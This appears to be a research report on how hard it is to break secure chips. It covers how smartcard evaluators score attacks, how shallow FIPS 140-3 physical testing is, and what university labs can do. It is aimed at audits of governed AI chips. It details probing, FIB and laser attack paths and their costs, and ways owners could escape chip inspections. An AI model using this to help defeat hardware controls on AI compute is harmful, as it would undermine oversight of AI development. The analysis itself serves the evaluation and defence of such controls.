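Evaluators score every successful attack in two parts, identification and exploitation, and add the points. Identification is the work of devising the attack and showing that it succeeds on the product. It should produce a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the work of a second attacker using the script to repeat the attack on another copy of the product. Evaluators often estimate this part instead of carrying it out.

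Smartcard evaluators score the difficulty of devising an attack separately from the difficulty of repeating it, which the general Common Criteria method does not do. They separate the two because a card issuer needs to know how difficult an attack would be once somebody had published a script for it. ENISA acknowledges that assuming publication is a worst case, since rival criminal groups might not share what they know.

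The table lists the points in ENISA's current rules. It omits the lowest level of each factor, which scores zero points: under an hour, a layman, public information, fewer than ten samples, no equipment, and open samples that are public or not needed.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
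| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple expert | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ | 9 | Not practical |
| Samples | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
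| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |

The product's resistance depends on the lowest total among successful attacks. Lomne matches the totals to the Common Criteria levels of vulnerability analysis.

| Lowest total | The product resists attackers with | Level |
|---|---|---|
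| 0–15 | No rating | AVA_VAN.1 |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate attack potential | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High attack potential | AVA_VAN.5 |

A smartcard chip therefore passes at AVA_VAN.5 if every attack the laboratory tries either fails or scores at least 31. The threshold was already 31 in Merle's early presentation.

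**Time** means the time an attacker would need, which may differ from the time the evaluator spent. ENISA thinks an evaluator is unlikely to attack a product for more than three months, and suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip. Evaluators may use the "over four months" level only if they have measurements to extrapolate from.

**Expertise** depends on what the attacker can do. A proficient attacker follows existing procedures and adjusts the settings, while an expert can invent an attack or adapt one to a new target. Operating a FIB is enough to count as expert. The "multiple expert" level is for attacks that combine strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography, regardless of how many people are on the team.

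**Knowledge** points reflect how closely the maker guards the information an attacker needs. In Lomne's examples, a confidential datasheet counts as "restricted", a design description as "sensitive" and software source code as "critical". The hardware source code belongs in the highest class, now called "critical+", for information that only a few individuals at the maker may see.

**Samples** are the copies of the product that the attacker uses up or has to compare. If the maker claims that the package contributes to security and the package is hard to remove, evaluators add as many as two points for identification and four for exploitation. In ENISA's example, a simple laser attack scores 18 on a bare die, but 24 if another chip is glued on top and the target cannot work without it.

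**Open samples** receive points only under identification, because a real attacker repeating the attack would have an ordinary product. The evaluator calculates the total with and without open samples and normally keeps the lower one. But the evaluator discards the lower total and rates the attack as not practical if all three of these conditions hold: the attack would be impractical without open samples, the samples are not publicly available, and the maker formally states that users cannot reach the function in question.

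If any factor is rated "not practical", even an attacker with high attack potential is considered unable to carry out the attack. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general limit on time where all cards share a key. Identification becomes impractical at 2,000 samples or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), rounded down, whichever is lower, where *n* is the number of products the maker expects to build. The limit for exploitation is the lower of 500 samples and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³). With 20,000 products, the limits are 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation.

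### Equipment classes by price

Evaluators classify equipment mainly by what it costs to buy, new or refurbished.

| Class | Purchase price | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to €10,000 | Voltage-glitching workstation, basic oscilloscope, simple light source |
| Specialised | €10,000–200,000 | Microprobing workstation, high-end laser workstation, thinning machine, low-end SEM, low-end FIB |
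| Bespoke | Over €200,000 | High-end SEM, high-end FIB, high-end emission microscope, chip reverse-engineering workstation |

If an attack needs several tools, the most expensive class normally determines the score. But if separate steps use clearly different specialised benches, those benches together count as bespoke, and if they use different bespoke machines, those count as multiple bespoke. ENISA also says that an attack using bespoke equipment should rate as at least moderate.

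The purchase price of equipment is only a rough guide to how easily an attacker can get access to it. ENISA notes that a bespoke classification "might be reconsidered" depending on the rental options and the work involved, but does not say how cheap or easy renting would have to be. In its view, manufacturers control most of the second-hand market and university laboratories may offer access, but skilled operators are scarce, so a customer may have to hire the operator along with the machine. Renting would make a FIB attack far less expensive than the purchase price suggests, since the attacker would pay for weeks of use instead of a whole machine.

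### A probing attack, scored

Lomne's tutorial includes an invasive attack on a hypothetical smartcard chip. The chip has a shield against probing, and the attacker wants to read the instructions that pass along an internal bus. The attacker uses the hardware source code and layout to plan the attack, gets past the shield with a focused ion beam, adds contact pads and reads the bus with a probing station. Devising the attack takes four weeks, and repeating it on another chip takes two weeks and a day.

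| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under one month for each part | 3 | 6 |
| Expertise: expert | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge: hardware source code, then none | 9 | 0 |
| Samples: fewer than ten | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment: FIB and probing station | 5 | 6 |
| Open samples: not required | 0 | Not allowed |
| Subtotal | 22 | 16 |

The total is 38, and it is the same under the current tables. The chip passes at the highest level, seven points above the minimum, even though the attack works and takes about a month.

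Schröder's example of probing a chip without countermeasures scores 23. That attack uses specialised equipment, takes less than a month to devise and less than a week to repeat, and requires no access to the confidential hardware design. The shielded chip scores 15 points more, and seven of those points come from the knowledge factor. Nearly half of the difference therefore depends on the maker keeping its design secret.

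An attacker without the source code would have to reverse-engineer the chip. Lomne estimated that physical attacks without the layout could take months or years. If the identification phase took over four months, the attack would gain three points for time but lose the nine for knowledge, and the total would fall to 32. It would rise to 36 if the evaluator counted reverse engineering as a second field of expertise and the attack needed a second bespoke machine.

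The option to rent equipment could change the verdict in such a close case. If a certifier decided that a FIB was easy enough to rent to count as specialised, the total would fall from 32 to 28 and the chip would fail. However, the attack also needs a probing station, so under the rule about clearly different specialised benches, the equipment would probably count as bespoke again.

A shared secret would have a larger effect. If the first attack revealed a master key common to every chip, nobody would have to repeat the attack, so the evaluator would give no exploitation points. Lomne's attack would then score 22. Even with ENISA's minimum of a moderate rating for bespoke equipment, the chip would fail at AVA_VAN.5.

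Cheaper attacks can be a bigger problem for a maker. Lomne also scores a laser attack on a banking card that takes three weeks to devise and less than a week to repeat. The attack scored 27 points in 2016 and would score 28 today, because sensitive open samples now count for five points instead of four. The card would fail because of this attack, which uses laser equipment costing tens of thousands of euros, while the slower FIB attack is acceptable.

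### What a pass at the top level means

A chip can pass at AVA_VAN.5 even if an attacker with surprisingly modest resources could break it. For example, a single expert with one bespoke machine, fewer than ten chips and only public information might take six weeks to devise an attack and another six weeks to repeat it. This attack scores 15 points for identification and 18 for exploitation, and the total of 33 is high enough that the chip could still pass. A wealthy company or a state could afford such an attack.

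The scale's top classes are so broad that it cannot distinguish strong attackers from much stronger ones. An attack that takes five months gets the same points for time as one that takes two years. Equipment adds at most 15 points, whether the machines cost half a million euros or a hundred million. The scale also has no factor for budget or number of staff, so it does not separate a national laboratory with ten teams working in parallel from a small company with the same types of machine.

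Some points may also represent obstacles that a state has already overcome. If a state had stolen the hardware source code in Lomne's example, the nine points for knowledge would no longer represent work it had to do, and the remaining 29 would put the attack in the moderate range. The limits on samples are also based on ordinary criminals. For a chip made in quantities of 100,000 or more, evaluators would treat an attack as impractical if each repetition took 500 samples, but a government with a large AI data centre might be willing to sacrifice that many chips for a valuable key.

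The score also applies to one attack path at a time, and only to paths that evaluators know about. O'Donoghue argues that the method handles attacks with several parts poorly, citing an attack on the secure area of a Qualcomm processor that combined four software vulnerabilities, each of which scored only six to eight points for identification. Evaluators are supposed to score the complete path, but for expertise and equipment they take the highest level any step requires instead of adding the steps together. A long chain of difficult discoveries may therefore score little more than a single discovery.

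Certificates can also go out of date. Once certifiers agree that an attack is established, evaluators stop giving points for the effort of developing it. A chip could therefore fail because of an attack that a similar chip was tested against and passed a few years earlier. The EUCC allows certifiers to reassess an unchanged product when the threats change, and to withdraw its certificate if it fails.

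Despite these limits, some certified chips may be hard for a state to break. A chip may pass because no attack succeeded at all, and its real resistance could be far above the threshold, but a certificate at AVA_VAN.5 does not show how far.

The score can also make an attack look easier than it would be in practice. O'Donoghue points out that many newer devices, unlike smartcards, have individual keys, so the attacker needs an easy way to repeat the attack. The exploitation score covers a single repetition, so Lomne's attack would score 38 even if the attacker had to repeat it on 1,000 chips. At 15 days per chip, that would take more than 40 years with one set of machines.

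## How deep does physical testing go in FIPS 140 laboratories?

Laboratories that test to FIPS 140-3, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, also attack security hardware, but with much simpler tools than smartcard laboratories use. A cryptographic module is any hardware, software or firmware that encrypts data and holds the keys, from a program library to a locked box in a bank's data centre. The accreditation rules do not require a laboratory to have a focused ion beam (FIB) system or a microprobing station, or to be able to delayer a chip, at any of the standard's four security levels. This matters because one proposal would audit governed AI chips to standards modelled on FIPS.

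### The programme and its laboratories

NIST, the US standards agency, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security have run the validation programme together since 1995. A vendor pays a commercial laboratory to test a module, and the two agencies review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information. According to the two agencies' *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), data protected by unvalidated cryptography in effect counts as unencrypted.

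NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the official text of FIPS 140-3, builds on two international standards. ISO/IEC 19790 lists requirements in 11 areas, including physical security, and ISO/IEC 24759 describes how to test them. The 2025 manual still refers to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, although ISO/IEC (2025) had already published a new one.

NIST (2022) sets the conditions for accreditation in a handbook for laboratories. At least two of a laboratory's staff must pass an exam of about 100 questions on the standard and the programme. Assessors then visit, typically for two or three days. Finally, the laboratory tests a trial module built by the programme, which may have deliberate faults and incomplete documentation. Passing the exam is the only requirement for becoming a certified tester, whereas smartcard certifiers require years of relevant experience.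 The accreditation covers modules at all four levels, so a laboratory needs no separate licence for Level 4. Government-run laboratories cannot apply.

Filtering NIST's public database shows how many Level 4 certificates are active and which laboratories did the testing. Totals from before autumn 2026 are a poor guide to the current number, because all certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 were due to expire that September. Lawlor (2025), of the testing company Lightship Security, reported that 236 modules were in process in September 2025 and estimated that the FIPS 140 validation programme had about 15 staff.

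### The four levels

Each FIPS 140 security level adds to the physical protection required by the level below it, according to summaries by the testing company atsec (2019) and in AMD's *Physical Security*.

| Level | Main physical requirements for hardware |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts |
| 2 | Coatings, seals or locks that show evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; numbered seals if the module uses seals; protection against probing through openings; erasure of unprotected secrets when the module detects tampering; protection against extreme temperatures and voltages, or tests of how the module behaves under them |
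| 4 | Tamper detection and response around the whole enclosure; built-in protection against extreme temperatures and voltages; protection against deliberately induced faults |

The standard covers single chips as well as boxes. For example, the chip in a US federal employee's identity card must meet the Level 3 physical requirements.

### What a tester does at Levels 3 and 4

ISO/IEC 24759 turns each requirement into a statement that must be true of the module, a list of evidence the vendor must supply, and steps for the tester to follow. NIST can change the required evidence and the tester's steps. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) sets out such changes, which show how a test works.

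If a vendor encases its module in hard resin, the resin must stay hard throughout the module's intended temperature range for use, storage and shipping. The vendor must describe the hardness and explain why it is appropriate. The tester then checks that the resin is as hard as the vendor specified at the lowest and highest temperatures in that range. The tester must report the method, tools and result, because NIST does not accept a simple yes or no.

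The vendor can build in sensors that continuously monitor temperature and voltage. If either leaves the normal range, the module must shut down or immediately erase its unprotected secrets. A vendor aiming for Level 3 may instead have the laboratory expose the module to extreme temperatures and voltages. The module passes if it continues to work normally, shuts down or erases those secrets.

Testers also check erasure directly by identifying the secrets the module holds, giving the erase command and then trying to use each secret in a cryptographic operation. They must also confirm that the module erases its secrets before anyone could compromise them.

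Testers also try to break through enclosures, remove coatings with tools or heat, and peel off seals without leaving marks. The manual's suggested tools include craft knives, a rotary tool, jeweller's screwdrivers, dentist's picks, a hammer, chisels, a heat gun and spray coolant. For Levels 3 and 4, NIST also requires a variable power supply, a temperature chamber, and an oscilloscope or logic analyser. Level 4 adds solvents for dissolving coatings, and tools for drilling or milling the enclosure and testing its tamper-detection layer. A laboratory may rent some of the equipment and carry out physical tests elsewhere, such as at a university.

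The solvents are the closest this list comes to an invasive attack on a chip. NIST also requires tools for "probing tests", but AMD's description of Level 3 refers to a probe pushed through an opening in the enclosure, not microprobing of the die.

These are minimum requirements, and a company could hold both a FIPS accreditation and a smartcard licence. A FIPS accreditation alone, even for testing at Level 4, is no evidence that a laboratory can do invasive work on a die.

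The time testers spend on an attack may vary too. Schaffer specifies the temperatures for the hardness test but no minimum number of hours, and NIST lets applicants decide how long to spend on the trial module. ENISA, by comparison, suggests about three person-months of testing for a new smartcard chip. Physical testing also remains manual. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, part of a project to automate validation, excludes it because of the nature of the tests.

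Two parts of the programme go somewhat deeper. Laboratories can apply for a separate accreditation in non-invasive testing at Levels 3 and 4, which requires testers to know power analysis and timing attacks. Vendors can also claim protection against attacks that the standard does not otherwise cover, and at Level 4 they must specify a way to test the claim. A vendor could in principle use this option to have a laboratory test a chip's resistance to circuit edit, but would not have to.

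### Compared with a smartcard evaluation

| | FIPS 140-3 at Levels 3 and 4 | Smartcard evaluation at AVA_VAN.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Checks listed requirements with prescribed tests | Searches for weaknesses and devises attacks on them |
| Main physical target | Enclosure, coating, covers and sensors | The die and its circuits |
| Equipment | Hand tools, drills, solvents, temperature chamber, oscilloscope | Also lasers, probe station, SEM and FIB |
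| Staff | At least two testers who have passed the exam | Specialists who together cover chip design, physics, cryptography and attack methods |
| Design data | Documentation and source code, used to check conformity | Similar material, used to choose and adjust attacks |
| Meaning of a pass | The module meets every applicable requirement for its level | Every attack tried either failed or scored at least 31 points |

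The main difference is that a FIPS tester has prescribed methods to follow and must tell the programme about any necessary departure from them. Access to design data is a smaller difference, since both kinds of laboratory may see source code.

The focus on listed requirements continues after certification. Outsiders who think a module should not have passed can ask the programme to review it, but they have to identify the specific requirement it fails. A module might be vulnerable to a new way of rewiring the die and still meet every requirement. The programme has a separate process for published vulnerabilities.

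NIST wants tests to be repeatable and results to be equivalent across laboratories, and the FIPS approach of using a drill and a list of tests makes this easier than an open-ended search would. Anyone can also buy the ISO standards that contain the requirements, while the smartcard industry restricts access to its catalogue of attacks. Two rival governments could therefore repeat each other's FIPS tests without joining the same confidential group.

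### Modules that erase their keys

A Level 4 module can also stop attacks that a smartcard chip cannot. A smartcard has no battery, so its sensors are off while an attacker opens the package. A larger module can carry its own power supply and monitor its enclosure even when unplugged. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes a foil that detects mechanical or chemical intrusion and makes the module erase its sensitive data. Utimaco has an interest in praising such modules because it sells them, but the principle is sound, since the key is gone before the attacker can put the die in a FIB if the erasure works.

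The attacker therefore has to get through the enclosure without setting off the sensors, or disable the module before it can respond. An ISO/IEC technical specification on physical attacks and defences (2015) covers machining, energy attacks and shaped charges, which are explosives that cut through material very quickly. NIST's minimum equipment for laboratories includes drilling and milling tools but no explosives, so an enclosure could pass at Level 4 without being tested against every attack in the specification.

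Erasure also protects only the data that the module erases. An attacker who wants to learn the chip's design can trigger every sensor, lose the keys and still delayer the die.

### Auditing AI chips to a FIPS-inspired standard

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests in a single sentence that routine audits against "FIPS-inspired standards tailored to AI hardware" could further reassure governments and operators. The audits would be one of several layers of defence, alongside measures such as deleting data when a chip detects tampering. The proposal does not specify a security level or the tests, and the paper says all these ideas need extensive research.

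If the new standard kept the FIPS test methods, a pass would still be useful because it would show that the chip's enclosure resists ordinary tools, that its keys become unusable after an erase command, and that it responds as required to abnormal temperatures and voltages. The French evaluators who attacked the WooKey storage device got past its memory protections with voltage pulses, so voltage sensors are relevant to governed AI chips. But a sensor that reacts to slow voltage changes might miss a very short pulse.

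A FIPS 140 pass would provide almost no evidence that the security module could withstand an attacker with a smartcard laboratory's equipment. The auditor would not have tried to probe the module's wires, edit its circuit or reconstruct its netlist, so the result would not indicate whether such an attack would take a month or several years. A smartcard evaluation at least gives a rough score for the attacks that succeed.

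Audits of installed chips could help more than the initial test does, depending on the attacker. The same publication distinguishes attackers who want to avoid detection from those who do not mind being caught. Someone who secretly edits chips in a data centre and puts them back might leave a broken seal or damaged coating for an inspector to find, but the risk of being caught would not deter a state that openly breaks an agreement.

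Inspectors could also miss an owner who has a laboratory extract a shared key from a few chips and then reports those chips as broken, because the remaining chips would show no damage. To catch this, inspectors would have to account for every chip, including the failed ones. The FIPS physical tests do not include this kind of accounting.

"Tailored" could mean adding tests on the die. These could build on NIST's existing guidance for cryptographic subsystems that form part of a larger chip. According to its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, NIST began in February 2026 to allow several such subsystems on one certificate under certain conditions. But auditors who had to attack the die would need much the same machines and skills as smartcard evaluators, and their results would depend more on individual ability.

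Smartcard evaluation is not a ready-made alternative either, because its evaluators had little experience of applying the AVA_VAN.5 level to other products. *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security* (Slegers, 2017), a conference talk, reports that smartcards accounted for 92% of AVA_VAN.5 certificates over the previous five years, although some entries in the data did not specify a level. FIPS laboratories test a wider range of products, including radios, storage devices and munitions. For a governed AI chip in a tamper-responsive enclosure, it would make sense to use FIPS-style tests on the enclosure and have a smartcard laboratory attack the security module inside.

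## What can university and public research laboratories do?

Smartcard laboratories keep their attack methods confidential, so outsiders learn about invasive attacks mainly from universities and public research institutes. Karadağ and colleagues call academic research the primary way public skill at hardware reverse engineering advances. The research groups' equipment varies widely. One German institute has nearly every machine needed to take a chip apart, while the best-known researcher at Cambridge had to borrow an ion beam from another department.

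### An institute with its own delayering and FIB tools

Fraunhofer EMFT is a microelectronics institute in Munich, within Germany's Fraunhofer network of applied research institutes. According to Fraunhofer EMFT's *Enhanced Security Standards Lab*, it has a milling machine that thins chips to a few micrometres and an ion-beam system that removes single metal layers evenly across a wide area. Its SEM takes images at under two nanometres per pixel and is stable enough to scan for several days. A combined FIB and SEM lets staff watch a chip as they modify it. They can also open a package and leave the chip working, and they extract the chip's layout from the images. The laboratory therefore has the tools to map a chip destructively and to perform circuit edits.

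EMFT offers much of this to customers. Fraunhofer EMFT's *IC analysis and package reliability testing* advertises failure analysis, patent analysis, and searches for copied designs or malicious changes to a circuit. It also shows an image of a 7 nm device, far newer than the chips in most academic papers. The image is good evidence that EMFT's microscope can resolve features on such a chip, but not that EMFT has done the much larger job of delayering a whole one without damage and turning thousands of images into a correct netlist.

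Germany's BSI has certified EMFT's site for developing and analysing security-critical chips, under Common Criteria requirements at assurance level 6. The certificate covers the working environment and is not the licence that a smartcard laboratory needs to evaluate products. But it makes it easier for a chip maker to give confidential work to EMFT.

Ansari's ranking of attackers lists specialised failure-analysis laboratories as a resource of states. This only partly fits EMFT, which is a public institute but also sells its services to private customers. Those customers would still have to persuade its staff that the job was legitimate.

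### Laboratories centred on lasers and side channels

Fraunhofer AISEC, in Garching near Munich, specialises in disturbing and measuring chips while they run. It shares senior staff with the Technical University of Munich, including Georg Sigl and Johanna Baehr, who helped develop the *CRESS* scale for reverse-engineering attacks.

Fraunhofer AISEC's best equipment is for laser fault injection. Its *Hardware Security Lab* describes a station with two independent laser beams, which can cause two errors in the same chip. This helps against countermeasures that would catch a single error, for example by doing a calculation twice and comparing the results. The laboratory can aim the beams at the front or back of the die, and it reports changing single bits on chips made at the 45 nm node. It also has equipment for voltage, clock and electromagnetic disturbances, and measures emissions with coils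 as small as 100 micrometres across.

A laser can't be focused to a spot much smaller than the wavelength of its light, which is around a micrometre for the infrared light that passes through silicon. As transistors shrink, the same spot covers more of them, so hitting a single bit gets harder. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Hardware Security* lists a 2022 paper by Selmke, Pollanka and colleagues on two-photon absorption, an optical effect they used to push the physical limits of laser attacks. Another 2022 paper, by Selmke, Strieder and colleagues, concerns laser attacks on "black box" cryptographic devices, whose internal design the attacker does not know. That attacker's situation is closer to an outsider's than a smartcard evaluator's is.

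AISEC claims that its researchers successfully attack even highly protected implementations, but the brochure gives no products, times or success rates. The laboratory says it has all the equipment to prepare chips for side-channel measurements. It doesn't advertise a FIB or full delayering, but it could turn to EMFT for those. The two already work together on a Bavarian chip-design centre.

In France, the engineering school Mines Saint-Étienne runs a similar facility at a microelectronics centre in Provence. The school's *Hardware Security* describes benches for laser fault injection, electrical tests, and the analysis of power use and electromagnetic emissions. A neighbouring platform called Micro-PackS opens packages, thins the silicon and mounts chips on test boards. The school shares the team with the research institute CEA-Leti, the card maker Gemalto and the chip maker STMicroelectronics.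 Users have individual access to an isolated work area and can keep their data on a removable drive. CEA-Leti also has a licensed evaluation laboratory, so people who attack chips for research may work closely with people who attack them for certification.

TU Berlin has contributed mainly to optical probing. Researchers have used optical attacks to extract keys from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuit the user can reconfigure. Many FPGAs load that circuit from an encrypted file each time they start, and anyone who gets the key can decrypt the design. Karadağ and colleagues count optical attacks as one of three ways to get around this encryption, along with side-channel analysis and flaws in how the maker implemented the protection. Berlin researchers have also used needles. A doctoral student in security and telecommunications at TU Berlin described both semi-invasive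 and fully invasive work in a conference talk transcribed by CCC, the German hacker association.

Two other groups are relevant mainly for their work on analysing microscope images. The University of Florida has a large hardware-security team, whose 2021 tutorial on image analysis and machine learning is one of the survey's main sources. At Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Deruo Cheng, Bah-Hwee Gwee and their colleagues have published methods since 2018 for recognising wires and vertical connections in images of delayered chips. Programs trained on one chip often do badly on another, which is a serious bottleneck. In a recent paper, they try to adapt a recognition program to a new chip without labelling that chip's images by hand.

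### Cambridge: good results from borrowed equipment

The University of Cambridge's TAMPER Laboratory lists only two researchers, Markus Kuhn and Sergei Skorobogatov. Kuhn's recent papers are mostly about emissions and side channels, while Skorobogatov did much of the group's work on opened chips. For his thesis, a colleague helped him operate the borrowed focused ion beam (FIB) machine, and the company Radiolinija let him use its semiconductor test equipment. Skorobogatov wrote that he had to improvise because many tools were too expensive or unavailable. He also saw an advantage in this, because a researcher who builds a new tool has something that even a rich laboratory can't yet buy.

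His best-known result did not require a FIB. In 2012 he and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs attacked the ProASIC3, an FPGA with military uses that was marketed as "virtually unbreakable". According to Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, they extracted its encryption key in 0.01 seconds with parts costing under $100. A conventional side-channel attack would have taken about an hour and required equipment worth $50,000 to $100,000. They also found a hidden access route, protected by its own key, through which an attacker could reprogram or disable the chip. The manufacturer confirmed that this was an interface for factory tests. Because the flaw was in the silicon, no update could remove it from chips already in use.

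The speed comparison comes from people who were promoting the technique commercially, but the manufacturer's confirmation makes the central finding hard to dismiss. The result is also evidence against judging a laboratory's ability by its equipment.

Another Cambridge experiment did open the chips, to read their flash memory. Flash stores each bit as an electric charge trapped inside a transistor. Ordinary delayering reveals the transistor but not the charge, so chipmakers used flash to protect against reverse engineering. *Direct charge measurement in Floating Gate transistors of Flash EEPROM* describes how Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods removed the silicon from the back of the die and read the charge with a scanning electron microscope.

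The team first loaded a known pattern into several copies of a 350 nm microcontroller so they could check the images against it. Each image covered 640 bytes and took about 9.5 seconds. At that rate, the microscope could image the whole 32-kilobyte memory in under ten minutes, about 250 times faster than earlier work with a scanning needle. The method also distinguished ones from zeros on a 210 nm smartcard chip, where the team could not load a pattern but knew how some of the data was arranged.

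The equipment was cheap by the standards of invasive work. The polishing machine cost about $6,000, and according to the paper, anyone could rent an SEM for under $100 an hour. The method had two important limits. The electron beam disturbs the stored charge, so after several images all the cells look the same. The signal is also weaker in modern chips, where a cell holds fewer than 1,000 electrons, compared with perhaps 100,000 in an old memory. Both test chips were already old technology when the team published in 2016.

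In *Teardown and feasibility study of IronKey* (2021), Skorobogatov took apart several generations of encrypted USB drives certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. He found potential flaws and suggested further research, but did not get as far as reading a locked drive. Still, nobody had published research on these drives before, although they were sold as the most secure of their kind.

Cambridge may now be less active in this field. According to university records, Skorobogatov's post in the computer science department ended in March 2023, and Franck Courbon, who led the flash experiment, has also left. A university with a group this small can lose its capability when one or two people leave, even if it keeps its microscopes.

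### Bochum: checking a chip against its design

The largest of these university groups is in Bochum, where Ruhr University and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy work closely together. Christof Paar leads much of the work. Eight researchers, each from one or both institutions, wrote the survey of 187 papers. The group is strongest in analysing images and netlists, and it develops HAL, one of the few open-source netlist tools that other researchers have adopted.

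Another laboratory at the university has a combined FIB and SEM. Ruhr University Bochum's *ThermoFisher DualBeam FIB-SEM Scios2* describes using the machine to cut very thin slices from samples for electron microscopy. Such machines are ordinary equipment in materials science, so a hardware-security group at a large university often has one nearby, even if the group doesn't use it.

Bochum's most informative experiment tested whether a customer could detect a hardware Trojan, a malicious change that a factory or someone in the supply chain makes to a chip. Thorben Moos had designed four chips for his doctorate at Bochum and had them manufactured, so the researchers had both the chips and the design files. Because they could not add Trojans to finished chips, a "red team" altered the design files at random positions, and a "blue team" had to find where the files and the chips differed without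 knowing what to look for.

The blue team removed silicon from the back until it reached the lowest layer, which contains the standard cells, the small blocks that perform logic operations. It photographed this layer with an SEM and aligned the pictures with the design. A program then searched for cells where the design had only filler, and for cells that looked different from others with the same label. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, reported these results:

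| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
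| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with false alarms on a tiny share of 3.4 million cells. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. A saboteur trying to avoid detection would probably replace cells, because this leaves the number of cells the same.

Debris and dust were a surprisingly large problem. They caused false alarms at 161 cells, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck or hair could hide a whole row. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers said that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would improve the detection rate, and that machine learning might find the changes they missed. These are reasonable hopes, but the team did not test them.

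The experiment is better evidence about inspection than about attack, because the blue team had the design files and only had to decide whether each cell matched them. An attacker without the files would also have to image the wiring layers and work out how more than a million cells connect. But an inspector relying on the same method would miss a change made only in the wiring, and could not return the examined chip to service.

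Size is another obstacle. At the rate for the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about five months of continuous work to cover 100 mm² of a single layer. A faster microscope or several working in parallel would shorten this, but they would be hard for a university to afford, though not for a state.

### How far behind are the universities?

The survey by Karadağ and colleagues covers 187 papers, 87 of which deal with recovering a netlist from a physical chip. Most of those 87 that name a process node used chips made at nodes between 180 nm and 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers address FinFETs, transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel that reached production around 2012. None addresses gate-all-around transistors, which have a gate surrounding the channel on every side and followed around 2022.

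The published work is also hard to check. Only 31 of the papers offered tools or data to the public, in 30 separate packages. The reviewers spent at least six hours, and usually more, on a package before giving up on it. They were able to test 18 papers and reproduced the key results of seven. At least one of those seven came from a member of the survey team, which presumably made it easier to reproduce.

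The figure of seven out of 187 is low mainly because most of the other papers had released nothing to test. When a test failed, it was usually because the original authors had left out images, netlists or scoring programs. The figure therefore reflects a lack of openness and is weak evidence of how many results are wrong. It still makes it risky to assume that a laboratory could apply a published method to a new chip.

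The survey concludes that academic capability has not kept pace with manufacturing. The costs and errors it describes make this plausible. Newer chips have smaller features and more transistors, and programs that analyse netlists usually assume the netlists are error-free.

Another explanation is that the best work exists and stays private. Several facts point this way:

- **Missing information.** While 40 papers on chips named the node they studied, 39 did not.
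- **Sharing by funder.** Among papers with defence funding or affiliations, 10% released tools or data. The share was 7% for papers with industry affiliations and 19% for the rest.
- **The researchers' own account.** The abstract of the Bochum paper, published by IACR (2022), the international association for cryptology research, calls the basic techniques well understood but complains of a "glaring lack of public case studies". Walendy, e7p and Becker, in *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk on the same experiment, describe them as relatively well known in industry.

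The Cambridge flash experiment is a precedent. IBM stated in 2000 that a conventional SEM could read individual bits in such memories, and four chip companies warned of the threat between 2005 and 2011. According to Courbon and colleagues, nobody had published a practical demonstration before theirs in 2016. Somebody in industry may have done it years earlier, or the companies may only have been guessing.

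None of this proves that laboratories are withholding results on leading-edge chips. A paper might leave out the node to avoid identifying a product, and the chip could just as well be old. Universities also have a strong reason to publish, because the first academic group to recover a full netlist from a gate-all-around chip would gain great prestige. It would probably find a way to announce the result even if it had to withhold the images.

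So universities are probably behind on recovering complete designs from new chips. Unpublished work is more likely at applied institutes such as EMFT, where customers expect confidentiality, and at contractors and government laboratories, which may never have intended to publish. The gap between published papers and current chips is therefore a fair measure of what an ordinary university group can do, but it is a poor guide to what a state could do.

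The survey also left out side-channel analysis, Trojan detection, dissertations and anything not written in English, so it does not cover the laser work at AISEC or whatever Chinese universities publish in Chinese. An attacker who wants one key may not need a complete netlist. Researchers broke into FPGAs, for example, by measuring emissions, probing them optically or finding design errors.

### Why researchers cannot simply share their images

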